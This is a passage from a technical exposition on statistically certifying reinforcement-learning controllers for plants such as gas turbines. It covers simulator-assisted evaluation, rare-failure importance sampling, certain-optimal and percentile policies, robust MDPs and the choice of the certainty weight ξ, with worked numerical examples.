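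The simulator is more useful for estimating an average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that corrects the simulated average with a few paired trials. As in PERRY, the correction is the average of Y − f over those pairs, where Y is the real score and f is the simulated score.

SureSim reduces the number of real trials needed only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

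Badithela and colleagues combined real and simulated trials to evaluate a robot arm that picks up objects. They used 60 real objects and 700 more in simulation, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. The 90% interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. By their measure, getting the same width without a simulator would have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot. For another policy, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator did not help. An engineer can estimate the correlation from a few dozen pairs of real and simulated trials before building thousands of simulated scenarios.

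Chen and Weng use a collection of simulators, without pairing, to determine how much to bet on the next real outcome. Only real outcomes change the wealth. If the simulators predict hardly any failures, the bets are large and a good policy passes quickly. If the simulators are wrong, the bets lose and the interval stays wide but valid. Across their experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of the comparison methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 real samples or fewer.

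Recording more than success or failure can also reduce the number of plant runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites an example in which establishing a difference between two policies takes 80 pass/fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score. On a turbine, the highest combustor pressure in each run is more informative than whether the turbine tripped. However, a bound on the average pressure does not bound the probability of a trip.

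Some methods bound the simulator's error directly. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a limit, for each state and control input, on the difference between simulated and real dynamics. Sampling the states more densely tightens this limit. The limit helps in designing a controller with a safety margin, but it applies to single steps, and small errors can add up over a long run.

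### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary simulation spends most of its runs on conditions that the policy handles easily. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) notes that safety-critical events rarely appear in simulated or test-ground experiments. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, estimating its rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million runs.

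Importance sampling can make this feasible. The engineer samples severe disturbances more often than they occur in reality and reweights the runs to correct for the difference. The weights are easier to control than in the tests on logs, because the engineer chooses which disturbances to oversample and by how much, and knows exactly how probable each one is in reality and in the trial runs.

Suppose that a turbine trips whenever a gust is more than four standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of 0.0032%. Ten thousand ordinary runs will probably contain no trip. If the engineer centres the gusts on the critical value, about half the runs end in a trip, and the weighted estimate has a relative standard error of only 2%. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) reported in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that an adaptive version of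 this sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation for a highway scenario with self-driving cars.

The shifted sample can miss a second kind of failure that the engineer has not thought of. If the turbine also trips when the wind is four standard deviations below average, the true failure probability is twice as high, but the sample will almost never include these cases. The estimate is then half the true probability, still with a standard error of 2%. Mixing in ordinary runs and several different shifts reduces this risk, but cannot rule out a failure that the simulator does not model.

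Other methods look for individual failures without estimating how often they occur. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes adaptive stress testing, which searches a simulator for disturbances that make the controller fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) samples in two stages to locate the boundary where a robot's success rate falls to 50%. Engineers can use such results to repair a policy or to exclude operating conditions. Most plants need a stricter limit than this boundary, because a policy operating just inside it still fails almost half the time. ROBOGATE also requires zero collisions, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. After 20 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 13.9%.

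If a search finds no failure, the search may have been weak. In CORE-RL's SafetyCar tests, uniform random sensor noise at level 0.05 made the TRPO-Lagrangian policy fail in 56% of runs, while an "adversarial" disturbance at level 0.06 left the failure rate at 4.7%. A worst-case disturbance should do at least as much damage as a random one of the same size, so either the two scales differ or the search fell far short of the worst case. An engineer should test a search method on a policy with a known fault before relying on a clean result. Runs from a search cannot count towards a Clopper–Pearson test, because their conditions do not follow the distribution expected in operation.

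### When conditions change

A certificate from trial runs applies to one version of the policy, one definition of failure, one length of run and one mix of conditions. The length matters because small risks accumulate. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of an emergency shutdown per day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year is 31%.

The mix of test conditions matters because the bound applies to an average over them. A policy could fail on every summer start from half load and still meet a 5% limit if such starts made up 4% of the test. If they made up 20% of operation, the policy would fail in at least 20% of runs. If the conditions stay the same and only their frequencies change, with none becoming more than c times as common as in the test, the failure probability can rise by a factor of at most c. For c = 3, a certified limit of 0.1% becomes 0.3%.

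This calculation does not cover conditions that were absent from the test. GS and colleagues changed the layout of the SafetyCar environment, and under the change they called mild, the PPO policy's failure rate rose from 19.5% to 90.9% and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's from 4.6% to 18.9%. Actuator noise had barely altered either rate, so the tests with it did not predict the effect of the new layout. On SafetyPointGoal, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy passed in nominal conditions but failed in 39% of runs when its sensors had Gaussian noise at level 0.05.

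The engineer should therefore record, along with the bound, the tested ranges of load, weather, fuel and sensor error, and have the existing controller take over when the plant operates outside those ranges. A software update, a replaced sensor or retraining on new data calls for a new test. Even within the tested ranges, wear can change how the plant responds, which is one reason to introduce a policy in stages and keep counting failures after it goes into service.

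## Computing the policy with the best guaranteed performance

Tests on logs and in trial runs evaluate an existing policy. If a policy fails the acceptance criterion only because its σ is large, the engineer can also compute the certain-optimal policy, which has the highest guaranteed performance at the chosen confidence level.

A closely related goal is the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor proposed in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*. Schneegass and colleagues call it independent work and the closest to their own. The criterion chooses a policy π and a bound y together:

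$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{such that}\quad\Pr\left[\rho(\pi,\tilde P)\ge y\right]\ge1-\delta.$$

Here P̃ is a plant model drawn from the posterior, and ρ is the policy's expected return in that model, averaged over the start states. Setting δ = 0.5 maximises the median return and δ = 0 the worst case, while practitioners often choose a small value such as 0.05 (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*). If ρ follows a normal distribution over the plausible models, the best y for a given policy is the average of ρ minus ξσ, with ξ = 2 for δ = 0.023. Under this assumption, the two goals are the same for a single start state.

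### Why one subtraction after learning fails

Schneegass and colleagues point out that σ(s,a), computed for the Q-function of an ordinarily learned policy, applies to taking action a once and following that policy from then on. It therefore doesn't give the uncertainty of a new policy that takes the action with the highest Q − ξσ in every state, because the new policy repeats its chosen action a every time it reaches state s.

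Suppose a plant stays in one operating state and has two burner settings, each with an estimated reward of 0.1 per step. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the familiar setting and 0.1 for the unfamiliar one, and the errors are independent. With γ = 0.9, always using the familiar setting is worth 1.0 ± 0.5, so its bound at ξ = 2 is 0. Using the unfamiliar setting once and the familiar one afterwards is also worth 1.0, but with a standard deviation of

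$$\sqrt{0.1^2+(0.9\times0.5)^2}=0.46,$$

which gives a bound of 0.08. The shortcut therefore selects the unfamiliar setting. Used permanently, that setting is worth 1.0 ± 1.0 and has a bound of −1.0.

The calculation for the single exception is correct, because one step at the unfamiliar setting adds a small independent error and removes part of an error that repeats in every other step. If the policy used the unfamiliar setting at every step, that setting's larger error would repeat instead.

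### The joint iteration

To keep σ and the policy consistent, Schneegass and colleagues update the Q-function, its covariance matrix C and the policy together. The algorithm starts with Q = 0, equal probabilities for all actions, and the errors of the estimated model in C. Pass number t has four steps:

1. In every state, find the action with the highest Q − ξσ, taking σ from the diagonal of C.
2. Raise that action's probability by 1/t, or to 1 if it is already closer than that, and shrink the other probabilities in proportion.
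3. Perform one Bellman step for Q under the new policy.
4. Update C with the derivatives of that step.

The gradual change in step 2 is necessary because the iteration may never settle if it switches completely to the best action each time. Suppose both burner settings have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the current plan uses setting 1, a single step at setting 2 lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.45, so the algorithm switches to setting 2. It then switches back to setting 1 for the same reason, and the policy changes on every pass.

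Stopping such an iteration early is dangerous because the reported bound can be higher than the policy's own bound. The matrix C collects errors from both settings in nearly equal shares, so σ approaches 0.354 and the reported bound approaches 0.29. But the policy at any pass uses only one setting, and the bound for that policy is 0.

Schneegass and colleagues describe another cause of oscillation. An action with a slightly lower value and a smaller uncertainty appears better as long as the rest of the plan avoids it. Once the policy adopts the action, the next pass includes the loss from taking it every time, so the algorithm switches back and the action appears better again.

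With a step size of 1/t on pass t, the swings die out, since after 1,000 passes no probability can change by more than 0.1 percentage points in one pass. The sum of the steps (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) still grows without limit, so the policy can reach any mixture from any starting point. For the two equally uncertain settings, the policy settles at 50% each.

DUIPI, the approximation that needs less computation, also has a version of this iteration, but it cannot find that mixture because it ignores the covariance between the errors of the present step and the following steps. Only this covariance favours the setting that the policy is not using.

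### Why the best policy is usually randomised

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Certain-optimal policies are different, as a single decision shows. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 ± 0.5 each, with independent errors. At ξ = 2, each has a bound of 0. A policy that takes each action half the time also has an estimated value of 1.0, but the two errors partly cancel and the standard deviation falls to 0.5/√2 = 0.354. The bound is

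$$1.0-2\times0.354=0.29.$$

Schneegass and colleagues call this diversification. An investor who splits money between two shares reduces risk in the same way.

Correlation between the two errors reduces the benefit of mixing the actions. If the correlation is 0.8, the even mixture has a bound of only 0.05. High correlations are likely when both actions lead to the same states, because their value estimates then share most of their errors.

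The two actions need not be equally good. If their errors are independent, adding a little of the second action raises the bound whenever the first action's bound is below the second action's estimated value. However, a small gain in the bound can require a much larger loss in estimated value. If the second action's value is 0.3 ± 0.5, the policy with the highest bound still takes it about a fifth of the time. This raises the bound from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the estimated value from 1.0 to 0.85. Few plant managers would accept that exchange, so an engineer should check the estimated value as well as the bound.

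The joint iteration finds such mixtures only approximately. It compares the bounds of single exceptions, and in a problem with one decision, these bounds do not depend on the policy. The iteration would therefore never mix the two actions in the example above. It works better if the plant returns to the same state many times. For the familiar and unfamiliar burner settings, the best policy uses the familiar one 80% of the time and has a bound of 0.106. The iteration settles at 83%, with a bound of 0.102. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, the iteration would never use the unfamiliar setting, although the best policy would still use it 20% of the time.

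The best policy can also depend on where the run starts. Suppose every run begins with a step whose reward has a standard deviation of 1, then reaches a state with two actions. The first action is worth exactly 1.0, and the second is worth 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the bound is the estimate minus two standard deviations, the first action has the better bound in that state (1.0 compared with 0.8). From the start of the run, however, the second action's bound is better by 0.16 (ignoring discounting), because it raises the estimate by 0.2 and the total standard deviation only from 1 to 1.02. No policy is therefore best from both states. The joint iteration would choose the first action because it evaluates each action in the state where the controller takes it.

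### Running a randomised controller

If a controller chooses settings at random, an operator may see it react differently to the same readings and suspect a fault. A burner that changes its setting at random every minute will also wear out its valves. Drawing the setting once a day reduces both problems and, for the plant with two settings, gives the same bound. On a larger plant, a daily choice between two complete policies needs its own calculation, because switching between them within a run can lead to sequences of states that neither would produce alone. The owner of a fleet can avoid random numbers by running half the turbines on each policy, if the turbines are similar enough to share the same unknown parameters.

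Mixing actions reduces the risk of a poor average over many runs, but not the risk in a single run. In the example with two equal actions, each has a 2.3% chance of being worth less than zero, so a controller that picks one at random for a single run has the same 2.3% chance of picking a bad one. Likewise, a doctor who chooses between two such doses at random doesn't reduce an individual patient's risk. A hospital that did this for hundreds of patients would reduce the risk of a poor average result, but it would be assigning treatments at random, as in a clinical trial, which requires the patients' consent.

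A randomised controller also helps with later work, because engineers can use its recorded action probabilities to evaluate other policies from its logs.

If random choices are unacceptable, the engineer can search only among deterministic policies, as Behzadian and colleagues do. This restriction lowers the best guaranteed performance by an amount that depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. In the example, the reduction is 0.29 if the errors are independent and 0.05 if their correlation is 0.8.

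### Ten observations in a two-state system

Schneegass and colleagues applied the joint iteration to a log of ten steps from a system with two states and two actions. In state 1, nearly every reward was 1 under both actions. In state 2, action 1 earned rewards of 1 and 0, and action 2 earned 0, 1 and −1. Before seeing the data, they assumed that all transition probabilities were equally plausible and that average rewards were normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

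The table shows the policy and bound that they computed for each ξ. The last column, which follows from their other results, is the bound of the ordinary policy (ξ = 0).

| ξ | Action 1 in state 1 | Action 1 in state 2 | Bound | Ordinary policy's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| 2/3 | 67% | 100% | 0.202 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 61% | 78% | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 59% | 60% | −0.161 | −0.261 |
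| 3 | 58% | 55% | −0.409 | −0.602 |
| 4 | 57% | 52% | −0.663 | −0.943 |

The last column uses their results for negative ξ, which they suggest for competitions, where only an exceptional result wins. As ξ fell from 0 to −2, the policy stayed the same and its score rose by 0.341 per unit, so 0.341 must be the policy's standard deviation.

At ξ = 1, randomising adds only 0.026 to the bound. At ξ = 2, it adds 0.1, but the bound is still negative. With ten observations, no choice of policy can make up for the lack of data. Both policies would fail a criterion that requires an expected return above zero at 97.7% confidence.

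At high ξ, the policy chooses actions almost at random. This is reasonable when the log provides little evidence about which actions are better, but the learned policy then contains little information about how to control the system.

Schneegass and colleagues checked their results against random systems drawn from the same prior, and the computed policies approximately matched the best ones at each percentile. However, the comparison for the two-state system covered only nine fixed policies, which took action 1 always, half the time or never in each state, so it was too coarse to tell whether 59% is better than 50%. Their figures also show that the iteration can miss the best policy. At ξ = −3, it switched to a policy that scored 1.429, while the ordinary policy would have scored 0.421 + 3 × 0.341 = 1.444.

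### When the percentile problem has an exact solution

If only the rewards are uncertain, the engineer can solve the problem exactly. With known transition probabilities, every policy has a fixed discounted number of visits d(s,a) to each state and action, and its return is the sum of d(s,a)R(s,a). If the average rewards R̄ have normally distributed errors with covariance matrix Θ, the problem becomes

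$$\max_d\;d^{T}\bar R-\xi\sqrt{d^{T}\Theta d},$$

subject to linear equations that make the visits consistent with the transition probabilities. The objective is concave, so a standard solver cannot get stuck at a local maximum. The probability of action a in state s is then its share of the visits to s. For the familiar and unfamiliar burner settings, this calculation gives the 80% used above.

Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem much harder, because d then differs from one plausible plant to another. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) examined percentile criteria for both kinds of uncertainty and found that some forms can be solved efficiently while others are highly intractable. Behzadian and colleagues cite that work for the result that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known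 algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. An engineer therefore has to accept an approximation. The joint iteration gives an approximate best policy and an approximate bound. The main alternative solves a more cautious problem whose solution is still a valid lower bound.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust Markov decision process replaces the estimated model with a set of models, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. If the set contains the real plant with 95% probability, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the policy's true return with at least 95% confidence. This argument does not assume normality or require linearisation.

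The calculation is easy if the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case for each state and action is chosen independently of the others. The Bellman equation then becomes

$$v(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right],$$

where 𝒫 is the set of plausible transition probabilities for that state and action.

This approach has two drawbacks. All the sets must contain the truth at once, so each needs a much higher confidence level. For 1,000 states and five actions, 95% overall confidence requires 99.999% for each set, which corresponds to ξ = 4.3 instead of 1.64 if the errors are normal. The worst case also combines the most harmful error in every state, even if that combination is extremely unlikely.

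The shape of the sets can make the guarantee even looser. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single step to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is equivalent to 10, 10 and 1 observations of these states, so the bad state has an estimated probability of 4.8%. The paper's 80% set contains every combination of probabilities whose absolute differences from the estimates add up to at most 0.277. In the worst combination, the bad state has a probability of 18% and the expected return is 0.025. The actual 80% bound on the return is 0.17 according to the paper, and 0.15 when calculated exactly from the posterior.

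Most of the uncertainty in this example concerns how often each of the two good states occurs, which doesn't affect the return because their rewards are equal. But the set still has to be wide enough to cover this uncertainty, and the extra width makes the bad state more likely in the worst case. The problem grows with the number of states. In large samples at 95% confidence, the formula of Lobo and colleagues implies that a credible region is at least 1.7 times as wide as necessary in some direction with four states, and about five times with 50.

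Behzadian and colleagues reduce the waste by reshaping the set, weighting each successor state so that the set is narrow in directions that affect the return and wide in those that do not. For a simulated pole balanced on a cart, this raised the 95% guarantee from 23% to 88% of the return in the average model. On an inventory problem, the guarantee rose only from 3% to 10%, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to deploy the policy. With guarantees that use no prior, the same change improved the cart-pole result only from 22% to 23%, or to 31% with a different distance measure.

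*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the uncertainty with a sequence of nested sets of models, each with its own confidence level, instead of a single set that excludes every model outside it.

### Taking the percentile at every step

Lobo and colleagues do without an explicit set. Their Bellman equation is

$$v(s)=\max_a\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\!\left[\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'|s,a)\left(R(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right)\right],$$

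where value at risk, VaR, is the level that a quantity reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − α. To compute it, the engineer draws many models from the posterior and works out the expression in brackets for each model. For α = 0.05, the value at risk is the level that 95% of the results reach. The algorithm repeats this for all states and actions, keeps the best action in each state, and continues until v stops changing. Lobo and colleagues prove that it always converges to a single solution.

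For the earlier plant that either keeps running or trips, the method uses the lower limit for the success probability at every step. It therefore gives the exact bound of 2.64, while uncertainty propagation gives 2.36.

The method is much less accurate for a run through many different states. Suppose a run visits 25 states once each, and each state adds an independent error with standard deviation σ to the return. Ignoring discounting, the total standard deviation is 5σ, so a bound at ξ = 2 deducts 10σ. The step-by-step method instead deducts ξσ in each of the 25 states. To make the guarantee hold for all states at once, Lobo and colleagues divide the permitted error probability by the number of states, which raises ξ to 3.1. The total deduction is then 78σ, almost eight times as large as necessary. They consider the omission of correlations between states and actions the method's main limitation,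 but think that including them efficiently is infeasible.

The method was tested at 95% confidence by drawing new models from the posterior and measuring the return that each policy reached in 95% of them. In a model of pest control with 50 population levels, the step-by-step method reached −4,577, compared with −5,408 for the best credible-region method. On the inventory problem, the difference was small (458 compared with 454), and a method without a probabilistic guarantee did slightly better than both, with 461. For RiverSwim, the intervals overlap. Since the test models come from the same posterior as the training models, these results show how well each method optimises when the posterior is correct.

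### What the guarantee depends on

A wrong prior does more damage when an algorithm optimises the bound than when it evaluates a fixed policy, because the search favours actions whose uncertainty is underestimated. Suppose the log contains two trials each of 20 rare actions, all with a true success rate of 60%. At least one action almost certainly succeeded in both trials. With relative frequencies, its estimated success rate is 100% and its σ is zero, so its bound is also 100%. A well-known action with 90 successes in 100 trials has a bound of only 84% at ξ = 2. Raising ξ widens the gap, because it lowers only the well-known action's bound. With a uniform prior, the rare action has an estimate of 75% and a bound of 36%, so the algorithm prefers the well-known one.

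The assumption of normality can also change which policy is selected. Suppose policy A is worth 1, while policy B is worth 1 with 90% probability and 3 with 10% probability. Policy B is never worse, but its average is 1.2 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so its bound at ξ = 2 is 0 and the certain-optimal policy is A. Subtracting standard deviations penalises values above the average as much as values below it. The percentile criterion avoids this fault, since both policies score 1 for δ = 0.023. To detect such cases, the engineer can evaluate both the ordinary and the certain-optimal policy in 1,000 models from the posterior and compare the actual percentiles.

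The number of states the guarantee covers also matters. Schneegass and colleagues define their guarantee separately for each state and action. Lobo and colleagues' method bounds the values of all states together, which is more than the percentile criterion requires. An acceptance criterion with three named load points lies between the two and needs a correction for three bounds rather than for every state in the model.

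The remaining problem is whether the bound still holds for a policy selected using the same log. Under a Bayesian reading, the probability refers to the plants that could have produced this log. If the prior is correct, the bound is valid for whichever policy the algorithm selects, because the selection uses only the log. Under a frequentist reading, the plant is fixed and the probability refers to the different logs it might have produced. Some logs make certain policies look better than they are, and the search tends to select those policies, so a bound that is valid for a policy fixed in advance may not be valid for the selected one.

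In the earlier example, ten policies each have a true return of 10 and independent errors of 0.5. Each bound at ξ = 2 is too high in 2.3% of logs, but the highest of the ten is too high in 21%. Raising ξ to 2.84 would correct this for ten candidates. The joint iteration searches through infinitely many policies with correlated errors, so the engineer has no corresponding value of ξ to use. Robust sets avoid the problem because they cover all policies at once, which is partly why they are so large. Behzadian and colleagues state a frequentist criterion for the chosen policy and its bound together, and show that a set containing the true model with 95% probability satisfies it.

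The prior can remove the selection effect only if it describes how much the true returns of policies differ. Suppose the best-looking candidate has an estimate of 11.1 with an error of 0.5. With a flat prior, its bound is 10.1, which passes a threshold of 10. If the engineer knows that the true returns of such candidates vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule moves the estimate halfway toward 10, to 10.55, and reduces its standard deviation to 0.35. The policy then fails because its bound is 9.84. Without reliable knowledge of this kind, an engineer can compute the certain-optimal policy from one part of the log and the bound for the acceptance decision from held-out runs.

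## Choosing how much certainty to demand

The certainty weight ξ sets how much estimated return a certain-optimal policy gives up for a better guarantee. In experiments on a simulated archery target and a simulated gas turbine, moderate values of ξ raised average performance, even though a larger ξ ought to lower it.

With a correct prior, penalizing uncertainty cannot raise the average return, because the policy with the highest return averaged over all plausible plants has the highest expected return by definition. The penalty raises the average only if the estimates are systematically wrong, as estimates from sparse logs usually are.

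### Lucky results at the edge of the data

Schneegass and colleagues explain the gain by the border effect, in which ordinary learning tends to favour lucky results in rarely tried states. On the 5 × 5 archery target, an arrow shot from the middle square has a 50% chance of hitting. The chance falls to 39% from the four neighbouring squares and to between 6% and 28% from the 16 border squares.

Suppose a log contains 100 shots from the middle, half of them hits, and three shots from each border square. There is a 78% chance that at least one border square has two or more hits. Its estimated hit rate would then be at least 67%, so it would look better than the middle.

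A border square with two hits in three shots has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.05 for the middle. At ξ = 0.5, the border square still has the better bound (0.50 compared with 0.47), but at ξ = 1 the middle does (0.45 compared with 0.33). Raising ξ does not help if a border square has three hits in three shots, because its standard deviation is then zero. In this example, the chance of at least one such square is 12%.

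A good prior would also solve the problem. The average hit rate at the border is 17%. If the engineer adds ten imaginary shots with that hit rate to each border square, a square with two hits in three real shots gets an estimated hit rate of only 28%, and the archer stays in the middle even at ξ = 0. The certainty weight therefore partly substitutes for a prior that the engineer doesn't have.

A short calculation shows why this works more generally. Suppose that the true value v of every option lies within ξσ of its estimate v̂. If i is the option with the highest bound and j is truly the best, then

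$$v_i\ge\hat v_i-\xi\sigma_i\ge\hat v_j-\xi\sigma_j\ge v_j-2\xi\sigma_j.$$

The loss is at most 2ξσ, where σ is the uncertainty about the best option, no matter how little the engineer knows about the others. A learner that picks the highest estimate lacks this protection, because overestimating a single poorly known option can lead it to choose badly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the corresponding result for whole policies. Ordinary learning needs data that cover every candidate policy, while a cautious algorithm can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

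Caution helps when a good policy stays close to the recorded operation, but a cautious learner misses the best policy if it leads to regions the log hardly covers. Steier makes the same point about pessimistic algorithms, which avoid such regions even if their true value is high.

The border's share of the grid also grows with the number of sensor readings. On the archery target, 64% of the squares are on the border. A grid with four readings and five levels for each has 625 cells, and 544 of them (87%) are on the border, meaning that at least one reading is at its highest or lowest level.

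### Average reward on the archery target

The table shows the average reward that Schneegass and colleagues measured over 50 trials in the stochastic version, where a quarter of moves go wrong. The best possible policy earns 0.31.

| Observations | ξ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
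| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

With 2,500 observations, caution raises the archer's reward from 0.27 to the optimum, and any ξ between 0.5 and 4 is better than no caution. With 100 observations, the gain at ξ = 0.5 is small enough to be due to chance, and setting ξ = 2 reduces the reward by almost two thirds.

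The loss probably occurs because an archer who never shoots earns exactly zero, with no uncertainty. If half of n shots from a square hit, the estimated hit rate is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5/√(n − 1). The bound is above zero only if n is greater than 1 + ξ², so it takes at least six shots at ξ = 2 and at least 27 at ξ = 5. A log of 100 random actions contains only about 20 shots, spread over several squares, so at high ξ the archer chooses not to shoot.

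The best ξ rises with the amount of data, which Schneegass and colleagues attribute to falling uncertainty. In the version with deterministic moves, it rises from 0.5 with 100 observations to between 3 and 4 with 2,500. Engineers usually want caution because they have little data, but that is also when too much caution does the most harm.

### Average reward on the gas turbine

For the turbine, Schneegass and colleagues kept the number of observations at 10,000 and varied how many cells they divided the state into. They repeated the calculations with relative frequencies and with a uniform prior (α = 1).

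| Grid and estimates | ξ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 cells, frequencies | 0.736 | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| 625 cells, frequencies | 0.751 | 0.769 | 0.784 | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.815 |
| 1,296 cells, frequencies | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| 256 cells, uniform prior | 0.720 | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
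| 625 cells, uniform prior | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.749 | 0.777 | 0.787 | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| 1,296 cells, uniform prior | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.779 |

On the coarse grid with relative frequencies, caution raised the reward by 16%, from 0.736 to 0.855. The best rival method, a neural network, reached 0.861 but used 100,000 observations. Even the policies without caution did much better than the reference controller, whose reward was 0.53.

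The best grid depends on ξ. Without caution, the finest grid gives the best result with relative frequencies, but an engineer who chose it first could then reach at most 0.840. The coarse grid, which has about 39 observations per cell compared with eight on the finest, becomes the best only at high ξ.

The result of 0.855 is the highest of 42 in the table, so it is probably slightly too high, but its neighbours are close enough to rule out a fluke. Since it lies at the edge of the tested range, a larger ξ might do even better. ξ = 5 corresponds to a confidence level of 99.99997%, which nobody would demand of a turbine policy based on 10,000 observations. The archer's best ξ at 100 observations is 0.5, which corresponds to only 69%. The ξ with the best average therefore has little to do with the confidence an engineer needs.

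The results in both tables come from running the finished policies on the true simulated system. An engineer who could do the same on the plant would pick the best policy and wouldn't need ξ to choose. Without trials on the plant, the engineer has to set ξ some other way. The tables also contain only averages over the simulated trials, but caution is meant to prevent the occasional very bad policy, and Schneegass and colleagues do not report how bad the worst ones were.

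### Fixing ξ from the required confidence

The simplest rule is to take the confidence level from the acceptance criterion, which already reflects the losses from the two possible mistakes, and convert it into ξ. This needs no trials, and the engineer chooses ξ before seeing any results instead of selecting it from several values afterwards.

In the experiments, a fixed ξ of 2 improved the average in all six turbine settings and, with 500 or more observations, on the archery target. With only 100 observations on the archery target, it performed very badly. The engineer could have noticed this in advance by comparing the cautious policy's estimated value with the ordinary policy's. A large drop means the log is too small for that level of confidence and the cautious policy is mainly avoiding whatever is unknown.

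The engineer can also use one ξ to accept a policy and a smaller one to compute it. Suppose the threshold is 9.9 and the bound must hold at ξ = 2. The ordinary policy has an estimated value of 10.5 ± 0.4, so its bound is 9.7 and it fails. A policy computed with ξ = 1 has an estimated value of 10.4 ± 0.2, and one computed with ξ = 2 has an estimated value of 10.2 ± 0.08. Their bounds are 10.0 and 10.04, so both pass. The policy computed with ξ = 1 is the better choice because it meets the requirement and its estimated value is 0.2 higher.

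### Selecting ξ on held-out data

If average performance matters most, the engineer can use one part of the log to compute a policy for each of several values of ξ, and another part to compare the policies with an off-policy estimator. The acceptance test then needs a third part because of the selection effect.

The comparison does not have to be very precise. Confusing ξ = 4 with ξ = 5 on the coarse turbine grid would reduce the reward by less than 1%. The comparison has to detect failures like the archer's at ξ = 2, where the difference is much larger. The bigger problem is that the log covers cautious policies better than bold ones, so the estimates for small ξ are the least reliable. Choosing the ξ with the highest estimate can bring back the border effect. Using the highest lower bound instead requires another certainty weight.

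Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) raise a more basic objection in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if some method could assess policies more accurately than the learning algorithm does, the algorithm should use that method to learn. This is a good argument against re-scoring a policy on its own training data, but a weaker one against testing it on held-out data, which are useful because the algorithm has not used them.

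*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studied a controller that holds buses at stops to keep the intervals between them even. It trained policies with many different settings on the same historical data and ranked them, without trials, by their average estimated Q-value. The rank correlation with the actual returns was 0.67. If scores and returns were jointly normal, the higher-scoring of two policies would be the better one about 74% of the time. Some of the settings produced policies that learned nothing useful, and it is easier to identify those by score than to rank the good ones.

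The estimated Q-values in that study were too low. In the simulated humanoid tasks discussed earlier, however, the algorithm with the highest estimated values produced the worst policies. Ranking policies by estimated value is therefore easier to defend among variants of one cautious algorithm than across different algorithms.

### Penalties in neural methods

Neural networks rule out the full covariance matrix, so neural methods for learning from logs subtract a simpler penalty. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, give the version used by MOPO, a method that trains an ensemble of M models of the plant. It replaces the predicted reward by

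$$\hat R(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}R_m(s,a)-\eta\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' predictions of the state change. The algorithm then learns an ordinary policy from the reduced rewards.

The penalty weight η resembles ξ but has no associated confidence level. The disagreement σ is in sensor units such as degrees or bars, so η has to convert it into units of reward. The penalty is also deducted at every step, so if the plant stays at one operating point and γ = 0.99, the total deduction is 100 times the single-step penalty. As with the step-by-step percentile method, this is excessive unless the same error repeats at every step.

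Other methods lower the Q-values directly. Some train several Q-networks and use the smallest of their values. If the networks' errors are independent and normal, the smallest of two values is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the smallest of ten is 1.54 below it. The number of networks therefore acts as the certainty weight. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead searches for a Q-function that lies below the true one.

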